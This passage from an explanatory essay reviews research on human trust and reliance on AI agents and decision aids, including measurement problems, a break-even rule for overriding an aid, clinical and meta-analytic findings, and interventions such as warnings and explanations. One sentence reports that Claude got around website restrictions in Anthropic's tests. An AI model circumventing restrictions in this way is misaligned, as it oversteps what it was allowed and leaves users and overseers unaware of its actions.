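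Everyone in the study worked with the agent, so the study doesn't test whether people who trust an agent use it more. But it gives some reason to doubt that letting people see what the agent is about to do will make their trust accurate.

### What differs from a control room

The operator of the pasteurisation plant had one pump, two modes and a target temperature. Researchers could measure her reliance as the share of time she left the pump on automatic. An AI agent's tasks are open-ended, so it is much less clear how to measure reliance. Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, Dizon and colleagues counted messages, and Ma and colleagues judged how much of the decision-making a person kept.

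These measures can give opposite results. One designer in Ma and colleagues' study sent the agent only two messages. He pasted in the full instructions and asked for a plan to fulfil them, then asked whether the result met the requirements. His message count suggests he barely used the agent, but it did nearly all of the work. A weak correlation between trust and "reliance" on an agent could therefore mean that trust matters little, or only that the researchers used the wrong measure of reliance.

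The operator could also see when the pump was doing badly. The eleven people with label leakage saw high accuracy scores that looked like success. In Lee and See's loop, those scores would raise their trust instead of correcting it.

Careful reading may not be enough to catch such errors. Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Most of the errors visible in the text were caught by more than half of the participants, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against the numbers behind it.

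Software is one of the easier fields in which to check an AI agent's work, because people can run a program and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, so trust may grow more slowly there. About half of the agent actions it sampled from its customers were in software engineering, so many of the best records come from a field where mistakes are relatively easy to find.

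Finally, some of an agent's actions can't be undone. An operator who distrusts a pump can return it to manual control and will usually lose only some milk, but a student can't take back an email that an agent has sent. Claude estimated that only about 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but an agent takes many actions. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a job of 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of including at least one. The user may learn about it only afterwards, or never, as with the website restrictions that Claude got around in Anthropic's tests.

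When several agents work in sequence, people may not check the work of each one. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent designs a program, a second writes the code and a third reviews it. A developer who approves the design without reading it closely, and later reads only the code, still relies on the agent that produced the design. If a researcher asks how much the developer trusts "the agent", the developer will probably think of the one that wrote the code.

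## Whether well-placed trust improves results

People can give a machine more work without getting better results. In Ma and colleagues' study of professionals using a coding agent, trust had no clear relation to how valid the results were. But Muir and those who followed her hoped that calibrated trust would lead people to use machines well, not just often. Simple arithmetic shows that trust that matches a system's reliability doesn't necessarily lead people to use the system at the best possible rate, although Patton describes much of this work as assuming that it does.

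### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Describing appropriate reliance requires measuring both how often a person follows correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Researchers call rejecting correct advice *under-reliance* and following wrong advice *over-reliance*.

People often agree with a system they haven't relied on, so counting how often they agree, though simpler, would overstate their reliance. Suppose Priya has to decide whether each of 100 mushrooms is safe to eat. On her own she gets 80 right, an app gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on about 72 mushrooms and both wrong on about 2, so they will agree on about 74 before she looks at the app.

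To find out what the advice changed, researchers need to know what Priya thought before she saw it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them people answered, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again. Researchers can then focus on the 26 mushrooms where Priya's first answer differs from the app's. The app is right about 18 of them, and her *relative AI reliance* is the share of those 18 on which she switches to its answer. She is right about the other 8, and her *relative self-reliance* is the share of those 8 on which she keeps her own answer.

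If she switches to the app's answer on 12 of the 18 and keeps her own on 6 of the 8, she chooses correctly in most disagreements of both kinds. Her final score is 72 + 12 + 6 = 90, which is ten more than she would have got alone but the same as she would have got by copying the app.

This method has its own problems. People who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up than they would be in ordinary use. Most of the 22 experiments tested novices. Both measures also need a right answer to score against, and Benk and Sokol object that many decisions don't have one.

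### The break-even rule

Take a task with two possible answers and an aid that is right 90% of the time. Anyone who always follows it scores 90%.

Someone who knows that the aid is right 90% of the time might follow it on a random 90% of trials and choose the opposite on the rest. Out of 100 trials, she follows it on 90 and is right on 81 of them. On the other ten, she is right only when the aid is wrong, which happens about once. Although her belief about the aid is accurate, she scores 82%, eight points below the aid's own 90%. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she should follow it every time.

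Most people can tell to some extent when an aid is wrong. Suppose a third person overrides 40% of the aid's errors and 5% of its correct answers. In 100 trials, the aid makes 10 errors, of which she corrects 4, and gives 90 correct answers, of which she spoils 4.5. Her score is 90 + 4 − 4.5 = 89.5%. Although she is eight times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, she would have scored slightly higher, 90%, by accepting every answer.

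The general rule is easy to derive. Call the aid's reliability *p*, the share of its errors that she corrects *c*, and the share of its correct answers that she spoils *s*. Then:

score = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *s*

She beats the aid only if (1 − *p*) × *c* is greater than *p* × *s*, which means that *c* must be more than *p* / (1 − *p*) times *s*. With a 90% aid, the first rate must exceed nine times the second. With a 60% aid it only has to be one and a half times as high, but with a 99% aid it has to be 99 times as high. Someone who spoils one correct answer in a hundred would then have to catch 99% of the errors just to break even. (With more than two possible answers the bar is higher still, because a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.)

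The rule counts every mistake equally, but mistakes in real work often differ in how much harm they do. If each error she catches would have done twice as much harm as each one she introduces, her 4 corrections easily outweigh her 4.5 spoiled answers.

Her overall level of trust matters too. If she overrides the aid only when she is very sure, she might catch 12% of the errors and spoil 0.5% of the correct answers, for a score of 90.75%. That small gain depends on her having some ability to spot errors. Someone without that ability can't beat 90% at any level of trust. Someone who catches 40% of the errors and spoils only 1% of the correct answers scores 93.1%. Telling good outputs from bad therefore matters more than one's overall trust in the system. Two people who each agree with the aid on 90 trials out of 100 can score anything from 80% to 100%, depending on which ten answers they override.

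### What clinicians gained and lost

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a more general version of the rule. If people never abandon an answer on which they and the AI agree, the two together do better than either alone exactly when people are right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer against the AI's and when they switch to the AI's.

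Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and decided again. The combination outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven. Override rates can be calculated from the published counts, as shown here for one study in which the combination did not outperform both and one in which it did.

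| | Knee scans | Videos of colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Clinicians before the advice | 76% right | 77% right |
| Clinicians after the advice | 77% right | 80% right |
| AI's errors that clinicians avoided | 66% | 42% |
| AI's correct answers that clinicians spoiled | 20% | 5.5% |
| First rate divided by second | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed to beat the AI | 4.1 | 2.7 |

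The radiologists who read the knee scans avoided far more of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they were less accurate than the AI because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists rejected right and wrong answers at almost the same rates as the hypothetical person who scored 89.5%. Their overrides improved on the AI's results because their AI was right only 73% of the time.

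Judging by the counts from Campagner and colleagues, clinicians in all four failures lost accuracy mainly by not taking correct advice often enough. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 16% to 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues suggest that the failures show a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the clinicians had hardly stopped correcting the AI, since they kept a correct first answer about 85% to 91% of the time after seeing wrong advice.

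Results can also be good when reliance is not fully appropriate. In one of the successful studies, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians accepted correct advice only about a third of the time when they had made a mistake. They still scored 84% with the AI's help, compared with 83% on their own and 80% for the AI alone, because they were good at rejecting its errors.

### Doing worse than the aid

Even when people know exactly how reliable an aid is, they don't seem to make the best use of it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked 113 people across three experiments to judge whether patches of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The researchers truthfully told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and told them after each answer whether they had been correct. Participants were right about 84% of the time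 on their own and about 90% with the aid, three points less than if they had simply copied it.

In two of the experiments, the aid also rated how strong its evidence was, so people could see when to doubt it. Someone who combined these ratings ideally with their own judgement would have scored about 96%. But people did no better with the ratings than without them, and they remained inefficient even when they could win or lose points.

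Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's. In the closest model, people defer to the aid on a random 93% of trials and use their own judgement on the rest. This resembles the random strategy that scored 82%, but does less harm because people's own judgement is much better than choosing the opposite of what the aid recommends. Other details of people's answers didn't fit the model, so they were probably using a different strategy that was about as inefficient.

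A later study, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), found that people used an aid almost as well as possible when it was little better than chance, and much less efficiently as it became more reliable. The break-even rule suggests one reason. If an aid is right 55% of the time, people gain from overriding it when they are just over 1.2 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but if it is right 93% of the time, they need to be more than 13 times as likely.

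The best evidence that trust improves results comes from face matching. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with a simulated facial recognition system that they were told was right 95% of the time. Accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that people use aids very inefficiently in this task.

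People who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, gained more from it. The difference between trust and self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with the share of the possible improvement each person achieved. Carragher and colleagues asked about trust before people used the system on the test, so success with it can't explain the ratings, though it might have in Patton's experiments. Even so, the people who said they trusted the system scored below 95% on average. In fact, 127 of the 160 had predicted that they would score less than 95% with its help, although they only had to copy its answers to reach that score. They may have known that they would overrule it when they shouldn't.

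More trust was associated with better results here because the system outperformed nearly everyone and people tended to rely on it too little. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal-planning study, described earlier, more trust was associated with worse results. Trusting a system more tends to bring people's scores closer to the system's, which helps or hurts depending on how good the system is and which of its errors they would otherwise have caught.

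### From 106 experiments to 420 papers

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly on non-generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies relative ability as the decisive factor. Where the person was stronger than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). This fits the break-even rule, since the threshold is lower when the AI is weaker. There were also signs that the loss might fade. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, that people who created content with AI gained, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

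The newer evidence doesn't support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. But they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI by itself, so the second result rests on much less evidence than the first.

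AI agents did the searching, selection and extraction for this meta-analysis. A model from another developer checked samples of their work. It agreed with 90% of the first-round decisions and 83% of the second-round decisions it checked, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. A larger worry is that results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people working alone, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

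The negative figure means that, on the measure each experiment used, either the person or the AI would have done better alone than the two did together. It doesn't mean that AI made people worse. An employer may still want a person involved, for example because someone has to answer for the decision or because a few of the AI's mistakes would be very damaging.

One exception shows where the break-even rule stops applying. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve. If Priya's app can only label a mushroom "safe" or "poisonous", she can only accept or reject its answer. If she can ask it what to look for under the cap, she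 may reach an answer that neither she nor the app would have reached alone. Her success then depends on what she asks and how she uses the reply, as well as on which answers she accepts.

### Warnings, explanations and forced reflection

If the ability to tell good outputs from bad matters most, designers should be able to help by giving people better clues. Researchers have tried many ways to do this. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

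**Warnings** can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. But overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at spotting bad answers. If people only become warier, they will reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

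**Explanations** change how much people rely on automation, but often not in a helpful way. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

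The effort needed to check an explanation also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a route drawn through a maze is easier to trace than to find, whereas checking an explanation of why a contract is valid usually takes at least as much work as assessing the contract without it.

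Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Both findings can be true. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and adding explanations makes people follow 90% of its correct answers instead of 80%, and 70% of its wrong ones instead of 50%. In a two-choice task, their score rises from 77% to 84%, even though they follow more of the AI's wrong answers. They would score 90% if they always followed it. The explanations would therefore look like a success in an experiment that reported only accuracy and a failure in one that reported only over-reliance.

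**Uncertainty cues** should be a more direct remedy, because they mark the answers that people ought to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures with a language model's help. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test. But none generally improved appropriate reliance, and in some conditions people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also did not benefit from their aid's strength ratings.

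Outside the laboratory, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined about 369,000 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from chatbots. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. They did both more often when the chatbot had expressed uncertainty, with a slight tilt towards asking for support. The transcripts can't show whether the users were right to object, or whether they looked anything up elsewhere. But the answers gave users little help in checking them. The chatbots appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33%.

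**Forced reflection** makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own judgement first. According to *AI Watchdog*, this has reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have when people make single decisions. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such methods failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, especially among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

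Reducing over-reliance may also lead people to reject correct advice. In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, every clinician committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and in the four failures they then rejected most of the correct advice they needed. No group saw the advice first, so it isn't clear how much committing first contributed to these rejections. Even so, a hospital that adopts forced reflection should track how often its staff reject correct advice, as well as how many AI errors they catch.

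None of these experiments on language models clearly shows that warnings, explanations or uncertainty cues improve people's decisions by helping them tell good answers from bad. Dividing the work may be more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, they did better together, relative to both people alone and the better of the two alone. Someone who does the parts she is better at and leaves the rest to the AI has fewer of its answers to judge. The finding comes from an exploratory comparison between experiments that differed in other ways, so it still needs a direct test.
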